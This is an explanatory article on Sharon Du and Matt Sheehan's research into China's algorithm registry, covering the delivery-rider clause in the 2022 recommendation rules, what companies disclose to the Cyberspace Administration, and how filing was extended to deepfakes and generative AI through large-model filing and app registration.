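# Sharon Du on China's algorithm registry and AI regulation

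## Who is Sharon Du, and how did the rules she studied come about?

Sharon Du is a former junior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. She and Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie senior fellow who studies Chinese technology policy, wrote two short articles on how China regulates the algorithms behind its biggest apps. In early November 2022, Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, traced a clause on workers' rights to a magazine investigation. Five weeks later, Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the user manual for the algorithm registry, a government database of algorithms, for clues about what companies must disclose. Neither article distinguishes Du's contributions from Sheehan's.

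Du was in the final year of a degree at Stanford University when Carnegie offered her the fellowship, according to Stanford News' *Sharon Du selected as a 2022 James C. Gaither Junior Fellow*. The fellowship is a one-year job in which new graduates work as research assistants to Carnegie's senior scholars. Du joined the Asia Program to work on US-China relations, and planned to start a joint degree in law and East Asian studies at Yale in 2023.

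### The regulator, the rules and the duty to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator. It dates from 2014, and its main job has always been to control online content, though it has since taken on cybersecurity and data policy (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). It is part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has an identity within the government.

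In August 2021 the CAC published a draft regulation on algorithmic recommendation. It issued the final text on 31 December, together with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator, and these recommendation rules took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules define recommendation algorithms more broadly than the everyday sense of software that picks the next video or ranks the news. Article 2, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), also covers software that generates content, filters searches, or does "dispatching and decision-making". Because of that last category, a regulation largely about news feeds also applies to the systems that direct couriers.

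Most of the text concerns content. Providers must spread "positive energy" and have staff manually adjust lists of trending topics to fit official values. Users gain the right to turn off recommendations and delete the tags an app uses to profile them. The text also bans unreasonable price discrimination, and Article 20 covers workers. It does not use the term "artificial intelligence".

Only providers of services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities" have to report their algorithms to the CAC, and none of the regulation's 35 articles defines these terms. The obvious reading is a service through which many people might form a view or organise themselves, but the regulator decides which services qualify. Many companies were unsure at first whether they had to report. Sheehan notes that the first published entries ranged from search filters to apps that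 recommend parenting tips.

A service that meets this public opinion test must make a filing, or *beian*. Filing is a long-standing administrative practice in China. People and companies give the state basic details of things such as a building project, a book or the colour of a car, and the state keeps a record. In principle, they don't need its permission. Under the recommendation rules, a provider has ten working days from launch to submit its details, including an assessment of its own algorithm. If the papers are complete, the authorities have thirty working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry.

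### From a delivery countdown to a clause on workers

When Sheehan and Du looked at food delivery, the industry employed about 6 million riders, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held almost 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders and set a time limit for each one, and late riders paid heavy fines. Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*, a 2021 issue of a newsletter on Chinese policy, reproduces figures showing that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018.

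Part of the problem was a feedback loop. Riders met tight deadlines by speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic. The system learned from those trips and shortened its later time estimates. One rider in suburban Shanghai estimated that going the wrong way saved him five minutes per delivery. Another thought he would complete half as many orders a day if he obeyed every traffic law. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied riders, called this rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm", meaning the riders' response to a system they could not challenge.

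All this reached the wider public on 8 September 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* ("People") published a long investigation titled "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publishing house but has a record of publishing risky stories. The investigation drew on dozens of interviews with riders, company staff and academics. The apps had sent riders the wrong way down streets and shown them routes that went through walls. One rider had watched a colleague die in traffic. Another had found his account deleted after he asked for compensation for an injury at work. Within a month the piece had more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo alone.

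State media joined the criticism. Bai Yansong, a leading television anchor, urged the platforms to treat riders as people, not machines, and the state broadcaster's finance channel called for some oversight after years of lax treatment. The companies had responded within a day of publication. Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me gave customers a button to wait five minutes longer. Critics pointed out that the button left customers to fix the company's problem. In January 2021, an Ele.me rider self-immolated over 5,000 yuan (about $770) in withheld wages.

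Sheehan and Du give some of the credit to timing. They doubt that any official ordered the article, an exposé of Meituan and Ele.me, but they suspect it might have been too inflammatory to print a few years earlier, when the government was still championing its platform companies. By late 2020 the leadership had turned against those companies. It cancelled the stock market listing of Ant, the finance affiliate of the e-commerce group Alibaba. In April 2021 it fined Alibaba, which also owned Ele.me, $2.8 billion, as the news site Sixth Tone reported, and it later fined Meituan $530 million.

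The policy response came on 26 July 2021, when seven agencies, led by the market regulator and including the CAC, issued ten points on the treatment of food delivery workers. The agencies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, use a "moderate algorithm" instead (the Chinese phrase means roughly "taking the middle"), and relax their time limits. Sheehan and Du place this demand in the document's first provision, but in Pekingnology's full translation it is in the second, after a point on minimum pay. The error doesn't affect their argument. Under the third point, after four hours of continuous deliveries, a rider should get a fatigue warning and no new orders for 20 minutes. Meituan lost about $60 billion in market value in two days. But guidelines of this kind have no legal force until regulations implement them, as TechNode noted in *China vows to improve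 food delivery labor rights* (2021).

A month later the CAC put a clause on workers into its draft recommendation rules. Under Article 17 of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), companies that dispatch workers had to "establish and perfect" the algorithms for orders, pay, hours and rewards, and ensure workers' rights. In the final text this became Article 20, which for the first time names pay and rest as rights that the company must protect. Sheehan and Du attribute that wording to the draft, which slightly overstates what the draft said.

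Article 20 also has a weakness that their article does not mention. The rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches of certain articles, including the duty to file, but Article 20 is not one of them. The authorities can punish a breach of it only under whatever other laws apply. A platform can therefore be fined under these rules for refusing to register its dispatch algorithm, but not for setting the algorithm too tight.

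Riders who campaigned for themselves fared much worse than the journalists. Police detained those who organised strikes independently, and arrested a prominent labour organiser shortly after the self-immolation of January 2021. Sheehan and Du regard this as a long-standing practice, in which the state arrests organisers and then makes policy on their grievances.

Both companies are in the registry, and their public entries focus on how much time riders get. Meituan wrote that its system calculates four estimates of the delivery time and shows the longest on the order page, but it did not publish the estimates, so readers can't tell how generous the longest one is. Ele.me wrote that it does not use the minimum delivery time, and described ways for riders to ask for more time in difficult conditions. The entries contain only what each company chose to tell its regulator and the public, but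 an employee at one of the two offered some corroboration, telling Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithm had been a top engineering priority.

Sheehan and Du also leave a small gap in their reasoning when they write that the inclusion of dispatch algorithms in the rules forced the two companies to file. Article 2 only brings such software within the scope of the rules. The duty to file depends on the public opinion test, and the text includes no explanation of how a system for routing couriers could sway opinion or mobilise society. The CAC evidently interpreted the test broadly.

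### How much one case can show

Sheehan and Du argue that China's algorithm rules are mainly meant to address the country's own social, economic and political problems. They wrote for foreign readers, who they felt were asking the wrong question. People outside China treated the rules as a move in a geopolitical contest and wondered whether China was "ahead" or would export its model. The Communist Party has the final say on what counts as a problem and how to solve it, but journalists, academics and an angry public can shape a regulation if their aims match the Party's or at least do not conflict with them.

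Evidence in the riders' case has become stronger since 2022. The original article mostly inferred that the outcry led to the rules, because they followed within a year and dealt with the same complaints. Sheehan later spoke to advisers who had worked on the drafting, and they said the *Renwu* article and the outcry had prompted the worker provisions. Evidence on Chinese rule-making is rarely more direct, though these advisers are unnamed and were explaining their own work after the fact. The cabinet also had its own reasons to want flexible workers insured and paid. In July 2021, Premier Li Keqiang spoke of more than 200 million people in flexible employment, many of them migrant workers.

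But the advisers were explaining the provisions on workers, and the regulation as a whole has a different origin. Sheehan traces it to Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories by what each reader liked. In late 2016 its founder said publicly that the app needed no editor-in-chief. The Party's flagship newspaper rebuked him, a run of hostile articles followed in 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The Party wanted to decide which news people saw, and that concern would probably have led to a regulation even if the delivery riders' problems had never come up. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) puts information control first among the goals of Chinese AI rules and the technology's social effects second. This is consistent with the thesis about domestic problems, since control of the news is also a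 domestic concern. But "responding to public desires", which Sheehan and Du also list among the Party's motives, explains less of the text than the riders' story might suggest. Sheehan and Du claim only that riders, journalists and academics helped to shape "one part" of the rules.

One case cannot show how often this kind of influence works, especially one chosen because the influence succeeded. An estimate would also need to include the investigations that went viral and changed nothing, and those that censors removed before they could spread. The article includes one example of suppression, an interview with a coronavirus whistleblower that *Renwu* ran in March 2020. The magazine published the story that contributed to a regulation in the same year, which fits the claim that everything depends on what the Party is ready to hear.

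The evidence that foreign scholars influenced the rules is weaker. Sheehan and Du point out that Sun Ping and *Renwu* drew on American writers, including an anthropologist who studies algorithms as culture, and conclude that foreign ideas can have a small influence on Chinese rules. But nobody has shown that any wording in Article 20 would differ without these citations, and Sheehan and Du concede that this is not a direct way to change policy.

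### Whether the delivery algorithms changed

They did change, judging by evidence from 2025 and 2026, but much of the change came years after the clause on workers and under new pressure. Early in 2024, Sheehan could cite only anecdotes, which suggested that the work was still gruelling. The Next Web, in *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers*, judged that platforms had implemented a related set of 2021 guidelines only narrowly and that delivery times had kept shrinking, though it gave no figures for the later years.

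Some newer measures target the feedback loop itself. Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) told a city legislator in *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025) that platforms had replaced the exact delivery time with a window, and had excluded implausibly fast trips and trips involving traffic violations from the data behind their estimates. A year later, it reported in *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026) that the main platforms' minimum assessment time for short trips was 30 minutes. In Suzhou, a rider's app now adds time spent at red lights back to the delivery window, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026).

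By November 2026, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale (formerly Ele.me) had also stopped fining riders for lateness, and eighteen large platforms had signed agreements on their work rules and algorithms in a process led by the official trade union federation. 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, adds that a late Meituan rider now loses points instead of pay, and that a rider with too few points must take training or stop accepting orders for a while. Earlier reforms had mostly been the companies' own trials and were uneven from city to city.

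Nearly all of this comes from companies, officials and state media, and none of them has published a series of delivery times that outsiders could check. In some pilot cities, the share of late orders rose by only about 0.8 percent after the fines ended, and complaints fell by 12 percent, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). Huang Lixiang, a rider quoted there, is usually punctual and said the end of the fines made little difference to him, but he would still like another five or ten minutes per delivery.

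## What does the registry ask of companies, and how much does the regulator learn?

For their December 2022 article, Sheehan and Du compared the registry's first batch of thirty public entries, which the CAC had released that August, with its user manual. The manual, a PDF that anyone could download from the registry's website, has screenshots of the online form that companies fill in. If the form has a field that the public entries lack, companies are giving the regulator information that they don't give the public. Because the manual leaves out some pages of the form and shows the others blank, Sheehan and Du could see many of the questions but none of the confidential answers.

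### What the public can read

A public entry is usually a single page with six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals" and "Algorithm Operating Mechanism". Sheehan and Du's example is the entry for "hot search", the list of trending topics on Weibo. The description comes down to one formula:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

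They remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could have guessed as much. A reader who doesn't have the coefficient can't use the formula to predict the ranking. Suppose the three popularity figures for topic A add up to 100 and its coefficient is 1.0, so it scores 100. If the figures for topic B add up to 70, a coefficient of 1.5 gives B a score of 105 and first place, while a coefficient of 1.4 gives it 98 and second place. The order flips at about 1.43. The formula also doesn't specify how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, and it has no term for the manual adjustments that the recommendation rules require for trending lists.

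Some companies wrote more. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, listed the behaviour it tracks, such as clicks, viewing time, shares and dislikes, and explained that a model uses this to estimate how likely a user is to interact with a video. To keep users out of an "information cocoon", where they see only what they already like, Douyin adds some videos from categories they rarely watch and some random ones. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, from August 2022, includes a translation of the entry. The entry gives readers a rough idea of the system, so Sheehan and Du's view that the entries are almost devoid of meaningful detail seems a bit harsh here. But Douyin gave no weights or proportions, and without them nobody outside the company can work out what the app will show to whom.

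The rules allow this vagueness. Companies draft their own public entries, and Article 16, in DigiChina's translation, only requires them to publicise an algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms "in a suitable manner". Liu Tianlong (2025), a Chinese law student writing in a university journal, still thought that the required content of filings was unclear and that a proper mechanism for disclosure was missing.

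Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, called the information in the public list "surface level" in a BBC report from the same month, *Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government*. But she thought it remarkable that the registrations were public, and knew of no other country where people could look up such a list.

### What only the regulator sees

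Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, reviewed the official documents and found that a company must first submit its business licence, its legal representative's identification, and the identification and proof of employment of the person responsible for the algorithm. It then describes the product, including the number of monthly users, the controls over personalisation and the protections for young people. According to a filing guide from the Guangzhou city government, the filing also includes a signed letter of commitment and an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security.

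The pages on the algorithm itself begin with its name, type, version and launch date. Sheehan and Du were more interested in two later pages. On one, companies enter the name and source of each data set used to train the model, whether open-source or their own, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On the other, they upload a security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual also mentions sections on "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but has no screenshots of them.

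Sheehan and Du conclude from this that the registry requires "both more and less than previously understood". Companies must disclose information that never appears in the public entries, but they do not appear to give the government their code or direct access to their algorithms, which some observers had assumed they did.

The first half of this conclusion was less new than the article implies. Article 24 of the rules, available in English since January 2022, requires companies to report their name, form of service, field of application, algorithm type, self-assessment report and "content intended to be publicized". Readers could infer from that last item that the rest would stay confidential. The questions about training data and biometric information come only from the manual, but Pekingnology had already translated its screenshots in August. Bloomberg had also listed the same confidential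 items in a report that TechCentral republished. Sheehan and Du's contribution was to compare the form with the public entries and ask what a regulator could do with the difference.

Sheehan and Du may also have overstated what the form requires about training data. They describe a requirement to list the data sets, but Pekingnology read the same part of the form as optional, meaning a company could leave all of it blank. Pi and colleagues include data sources in the core information for a filing, which supports Sheehan and Du's reading, but they don't discuss whether companies can skip the field. The form may have changed after August 2022, or one of the readings may be wrong. The data sets are the most concrete item on the list, so if companies can leave them out, much of the extra information the regulator gets depends on the self-assessment.

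### Did companies hand over their code?

Press reports in August 2022 had raised the idea that Sheehan and Du set out to correct, though more as a suspicion than as a claim. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants Share Details of Prized Algorithms With Beijing* (2022) noted that the public list contained no code, but that it was unclear how much of their underlying software companies had shown regulators in private. Fortune's *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (2022) quoted Schaefer describing a public list of "every piece of code" that manages people's online decisions, which could be misread to mean that the list contained the code itself. She was more precise with the BBC, saying it didn't look as if the companies had submitted the algorithms themselves.

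Their correction has held up. The documents Pi and colleagues list for an ordinary algorithm filing include descriptions of the model's architecture and logic but no source code.

The regulator can also get information beyond what companies file. Article 28 of the rules, which Sheehan and Du do not discuss, allows the CAC and other agencies to carry out their own security assessments and requires companies to give them the "necessary" technical and data support. The text does not specify whether this could include code. Zhai Wei, a competition law scholar in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the CAC was asking only for basic information for now but might want more when it investigated violations. Article 29 requires officials to keep any commercial secrets they learn this way confidential.

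### What goes into the self-assessment

In 2022, Sheehan and Du did not know what the security self-assessment contained and thought it could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. They suspected that "security" might mean control over public expression, because the rules focus so heavily on the spread of information, but it could also cover the misuse of generative AI or attacks designed to fool a model.

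Pi and colleagues fill in much of this. The CAC has seven templates for different types of algorithm, and all seven require companies to explain how they reduce risks and protect users' rights. The other required topics vary:

| Type of algorithm | Further topics the company must cover |
|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Content governance, diversity of content |
| Information retrieval | Content governance, diversity of content |
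| Ranking and selection | Content governance, diversity of content |
| Content filtering | Content governance |
| Scheduling and dispatch | Evaluation of decisions, model security |
| Generative AI, technical support for other firms | Model security, data security |
| Generative AI, service to end users | Content governance, model security, data security |

"Content governance" here means controlling harmful material and promoting approved material, in what Chinese regulators call the content ecosystem. It appears in five of the seven templates, so Sheehan and Du's main suspicion was sound. But the assessments also cover more technical matters, as Sheehan and Du thought they might.

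Delivery platforms are in the registry under the public opinion test, yet the template for dispatch algorithms requires nothing on content. It is the only template that requires an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions, which is much closer to what riders complain about. Only the generative AI template requires companies to cover data security, although recommendation algorithms depend on personal data. For those algorithms, the regulator has to get information on data security from other parts of the form, such as the question about biometric data.

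These are still only the headings. A company could write a paragraph or fifty pages under each, and the completed reports are not public.

### Can the CAC check the answers?

Before accepting a filing, the regulator has to check only that it is complete, not that it is accurate. If the authorities later discover that materials are false, Article 33 lets them cancel the filing. In serious cases they can also suspend updates to the service and impose the same fine as for failing to file, which is trivial for large companies.

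Sheehan and Du had two reasons to doubt that officials would learn much, even from honest filings. One was that developers often can't explain why their own recommendation systems produce a particular result. Modern systems use deep learning, in which a model picks up patterns from huge amounts of data. Researchers are working on ways to explain the results, but Sheehan and Du were not sure these methods would ever be good enough for regulators to use.

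A later disclosure by Douyin illustrates the problem. In 2025 the company launched a website about its algorithms, separate from the registry. Feng reported in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* that it did so in response to public concern. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) summarises one of the models, known as a two-tower model. Douyin turns the features of users and videos into numbers. One deep learning model turns a user's numbers into a kind of digital fingerprint, and another does the same for each video. The closer a video's fingerprint is to the user's, the more likely Douyin is to recommend it, and the system can make this comparison without understanding what is in the video.

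This explanation is better than anything in the 2022 registry entry, and Douyin could give it without publishing code. But it explains the method, not individual results. If a regulator asks why one teenager keeps getting videos about extreme diets, the answer is that the fingerprints were close, for reasons that lie in numbers the models learned in training. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by testing what a system does, as Chinese authorities do in the separate large-model filing for generative AI.

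The other doubt was about the regulator's expertise. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to CAC officials. This is thin evidence, because it is a second-hand account of a single meeting and engineers explain their work that way to most people outside their field.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, but it concerns procedure and workload more than competence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. It describes the original algorithm filing as fairly easy and "largely a formality". For large-model filing, some of the lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced tests to other agencies, and one said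 that it struggled to keep up with the number of filings. The registry grew from thirty entries to 5,822 by November 2025, an average of nearly 150 a month.

Pi and colleagues describe the Chinese system as a whole as a form of approval before launch. For ordinary algorithms, though, they describe the review as a procedural check, and a company can file after its service has started. They also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily observe how officials verify the technical submissions, or whether they have the capacity to. The public evidence probably doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

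In the case of information cocoons, a filing clearly did not settle the matter. Douyin described its remedy in its public entry in 2022. But in 2025 the CAC was cracking down on "information bubbles", and Douyin introduced a new tool that lets users review what they have watched and adjust their preferences, according to Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*. The earlier remedy may have worked badly, or the CAC's standards may have risen, but either way the regulator wanted changes to the app itself.

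### Model cards and the Digital Services Act

Sheehan and Du found two comparable experiments abroad. One is the model card, a short document in which developers describe what a model is for, how well it performs and its limitations. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed model cards to make machine learning more accessible. Like the Chinese filings, many cards cover a model's architecture, its training data and its use of sensitive data.

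Model cards and China's registry filings differ in what they assess and for whom. A typical model card reports performance and often compares results across demographic groups so that readers can look for bias. The same document serves experts and ordinary readers. In China, companies write one version for the government and another for the public, and the main subject is security, which the government defines. Sheehan and Du think this reflects the Party's final say on such questions.

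Pi and colleagues found that China's requirements for recommendation and ranking algorithms focus particularly on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy. But the drafters of the recommendation rules removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final text, and the public entries don't give citizens the figures needed to check for bias.

The closest legal parallel was the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of the largest platforms and more transparency about recommendation algorithms. In December 2022 the Act was still so new that Sheehan and Du could not tell what form the transparency would take. The largest platforms published their first audit reports and risk assessments under the Act in late 2024. Outside auditors write the audit reports, which are public except for passages the platform withholds as confidential, whereas Chinese companies assess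 themselves and send the results to the regulator.

### Why a weak registry might still be useful

Despite these doubts, Sheehan and Du thought the registry could become important. Before it existed, they wrote, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". The CAC could use even a skeletal record of the country's influential algorithms to see where its information was poor, and as a base for further demands. Sheehan and Du compared the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet and social media. Many people found those attempts clumsy and expected them to fail, but the government gradually learned how the technology and the industry worked, and tightened its controls until they served its purposes.

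The registry could help the authorities apply Article 23 of the rules, which requires them to grade providers by factors such as the number of users, the importance of the data and the power to influence public opinion. Filings supply some of this information. Each filed algorithm also gets a number, which, as Schaefer pointed out, lets the CAC direct its enforcement at a particular algorithm. Even officials who don't know how a model works can find out that it exists, how many people use the product and who is responsible for it.

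The scaffolding argument is hard to test, because almost any weak registry could be described as a first step. It implies that the demands would grow, and they soon did. Two days after the article appeared, the CAC and two ministries issued rules on deepfakes with the same duty to file. By July 2023, when Sheehan returned to "regulatory scaffolding" in his own paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a draft regulation on generative AI also included that duty. This is good evidence that the registry was easy to reuse, but weaker evidence that officials learned from what companies had filed, since they could have written the same demands in response to the new technology without reading the self-assessments.

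## How was the registry extended to deepfakes and generative AI?

Sheehan and Du wrote very little about generative AI. Their November article briefly mentions a draft regulation on deepfakes, alongside the recommendation rules. In December, they listed the misuse of generative models among the things a security self-assessment might cover. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only nine days earlier. The two regulations that brought deepfakes and chatbots into the registry took effect later, the deep synthesis rules on 10 January 2023 and the generative AI measures on 15 August 2023.

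### Two regulations, one registry

Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. It covers much more than deepfake videos of celebrities. The law firm Han Kun's overview, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), includes synthetic speech, music and virtual people, and suggests that short-video platforms, AI dubbing tools and virtual idols may all come under the rules.

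The deep synthesis rules repeat the duty to file, with the same public opinion test, but apply it both to service providers, which offer the technology to users, and to technical supporters, which supply it to other businesses. The search company Baidu therefore has two entries for its ERNIE model, according to Bit Wise, the ChinaTalk contributor. It filed once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and once as a technical supporter, for the products it sells to companies. If the rules had covered only service providers, a developer that sold its model only to other businesses could have stayed out of the registry. Because one model can have two entries, counting entries does not give the number of models.

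The generative AI measures, which the government issued in July 2023, require chatbots to produce output that represents "core socialist values". They did not create a separate registry. Under Article 17, providers that meet the public opinion test must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under the recommendation rules. On paper, these were the same obligations a news feed had. In practice, most generative models, including the one behind Baidu's chatbot, go through algorithm filing under the deep synthesis rules, because the legal definitions of deep synthesis and generative AI overlap so much.

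Filings rose sharply from mid-2023, and almost all of the increase came from generative AI. Pi and colleagues found that by November 2025, generative AI services for end users made up 67 percent of the registry's 5,822 entries, and technical support for other firms made up another 20 percent. The remaining entries, about 740, include the feeds, trending lists and dispatch systems that Sheehan and Du had written about.

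The legal duty may not explain all of this growth. Several local governments pay subsidies to companies that complete a filing, and Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per algorithm, ten times the maximum fine under the recommendation rules. For some companies, the subsidy may have been a stronger reason to file than the fear of punishment.

### A second procedure grows up in practice

Article 17 does not explain what the security assessment involves. The April 2023 draft of the measures referred to an existing assessment for "new technologies and new applications", which dated from 2018 and also involved the police. Regulators used it for a while that summer, and some lawyers called the result "security assessment 2.0". After the final measures came out, a new procedure called large-model filing replaced it, with the CAC alone in charge. One lawyer interviewed by Bit Wise described the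 order of events: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

A company usually begins with an ordinary algorithm filing, and for many models the process ends there. If the public can use the product, through either a chat window or a developer interface, the company normally has to go through large-model filing as well. The lawyers disagreed about whether companies start this second stage themselves or wait for the CAC to ask.

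The company then submits documents that include five attachments: a security self-assessment report, the model's service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of keywords that the service blocks, and a set of questions for testing the model's answers. These relate much more directly to a chatbot's daily operation than the general descriptions in a registry entry do. An official with the keyword list can see which terms the company considers too sensitive and ask it to add more.

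The company also creates test accounts for the provincial cyberspace authorities to try the model before launch. If they don't like how it behaves, the company fine-tunes it (trains it further to change its answers) and they test it again, which can take several rounds. The government has not published what the testers look for, but all the insiders interviewed agreed that the main concern was content. Some insiders said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that these offices only forward the documents to the CAC in Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces.

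The two procedures compare as follows:

| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | Providers that meet the public opinion test, and technical supporters | Mainly providers of generative AI services open to the public |
| When | Within ten working days after launch | Before launch |
| Main materials | Details of the company, product and algorithm; self-assessment | Self-assessment, service agreement, annotation rules, blocked keywords, test questions |
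| What the authorities do | Check that the papers are complete | Test the model, sometimes over several rounds |

The difference in timing probably matters most. A video app could launch and submit its papers almost two weeks later, when it might already have millions of users. The developer of a public chatbot has to satisfy the authorities before launching it, and can't plan on a fixed launch date if they keep asking for changes.

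Sheehan and Du had found no sign that the registry gave the government direct access to algorithms. A test account does not give officials access to a model's code either, but it lets them ask the model their own questions, so they no longer depend entirely on what the company has written about it.

Formal rules have partly caught up. A national standard on the basic safety of generative AI services took effect in 2025, and in practice companies now use it as the benchmark for large-model filing. It requires them to audit their training data, monitor the model's output and manage risks after launch. But Pi and colleagues still found no explicit legal basis for the repeated offline consultations and tests with local CAC offices.

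### Registration or licence?

Scholars of Chinese AI policy have disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launching a public service. Sheehan, by contrast, wrote that regulators withheld their acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety, and so treated registration "more like a licensing regime".

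The disagreement matters because the Chinese government regulates generative AI fairly lightly if companies only have to register, whereas an approval requirement lets officials decide which models the public can use. That gives them a stronger tool for controlling speech, and possibly one for dealing with the dangers of more advanced AI in future.

Bit Wise's interviews with lawyers between April and June 2024 suggest that which description fits better depends largely on the procedure. Zhang's fits ordinary algorithm filing reasonably well. Sheehan's is better for chatbots and image generators open to the public, because the authorities try the product before its release and can block it.

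The interviews are not conclusive, because the lawyers are unnamed, some contradicted each other, and the process they described could change within three months. Sheehan also commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article, so the article isn't a wholly independent check on his view. But Pi and colleagues, who relied on official documents instead, reached a similar view. A company that fails to complete the process may be unable to launch its product or may have it taken down, and in extreme cases the individuals responsible can face criminal charges.

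Large-model filing still differs from an ordinary licence in that, according to one lawyer, a company can't really fail. If its model does not pass, it adjusts the model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. For a start-up that is running out of money, the delay could be as bad as a refusal, and there is probably no formal decision that it could challenge.

The strictness of the system is hard to measure because the CAC publishes only successful filings. The technology news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China in May 2024, about 45 percent of which had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily been rejected. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 models and may never have intended to offer them to the public.

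Bit Wise suggests that companies may try to avoid some of the burden by selling to businesses instead of consumers, or by launching abroad while they wait for approval at home, but it gives no evidence of how many have done either. Selling to businesses may not always work, since some insiders said the authorities had also asked for large-model filing for products meant only for business customers.

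### What the official numbers count

By August 2024, 190 generative AI services had completed large-model filing. By 31 October 2026, the total had reached 1,245, according to the CAC (国家网信办) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The same notice reports that 955 applications or features have completed registration.

Registration (*dengji*) here is separate from filing (*beian*) and simpler. It is for applications that directly call a model that has already gone through filing. A company that trains its own model and offers it to the public as a chatbot has to file. If a travel app adds an assistant that sends users' questions to that model and displays the answers, the app's developer only has to register with the local cyberspace office. The authorities have already examined the underlying model, so registration mainly gives them a record of where it is used.

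The two figures therefore shouldn't be added together to count Chinese AI models, because one filed model can be used in any number of registered applications. In September and October 2026, the authorities registered 224 applications but accepted only 133 new filings, so products built on other companies' models were added faster than services that needed their own filing. The new filings included three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human interaction.

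These numbers also don't match the algorithm registry, where generative AI already accounted for roughly 5,000 entries in November 2025. This is partly because companies such as Baidu file the same model in two roles, and partly because many models go through ordinary filing and never need the second stage. A figure for "registered AI models in China" could therefore be about 1,000 or about 5,000, depending on which list it comes from.

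The growth of the simpler procedure is consistent with what a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024. The lawyer said the CAC was considering whether to limit its thorough review to a smaller group of high-risk models because of its workload. The CAC had relaxed its security checks on data exports that spring, partly for the same reason. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve large-model filing and reduce the cost of compliance. The division between filing and registration does reduce the CAC's workload, but it depends on whether a product uses a model already on file, not on how dangerous the product is.

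### App stores and the unified system

Removal from app stores would hurt a large technology company far more than the fine for failing to file. Pi and colleagues report that some Chinese app stores, on regulators' instructions, have removed apps that did not comply and now ask for an algorithm filing number before listing a new one. The CAC also requires generative AI apps to display the name and filing or registration number of the model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page, so a store can check these without knowing how the model works.

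Apple has begun to collect the same kind of information. In November 2026 it added a compliance page to App Store Connect, where developers submit their apps, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The page is for apps distributed in mainland China that offer AI-generated content or have features subject to a security assessment. These include chatbots, image and video generators, and tools that edit voices or faces. Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, or by 31 January 2027 for existing apps. A developer that uses another company's technology may also have to upload an agreement permitting that use.

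The CAC also takes action against AI products directly. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, it dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is several times the number of services and applications on the CAC's two generative AI lists. But the figure covers rule-breaking products in general, so it can't be used to estimate how many companies had skipped filing.

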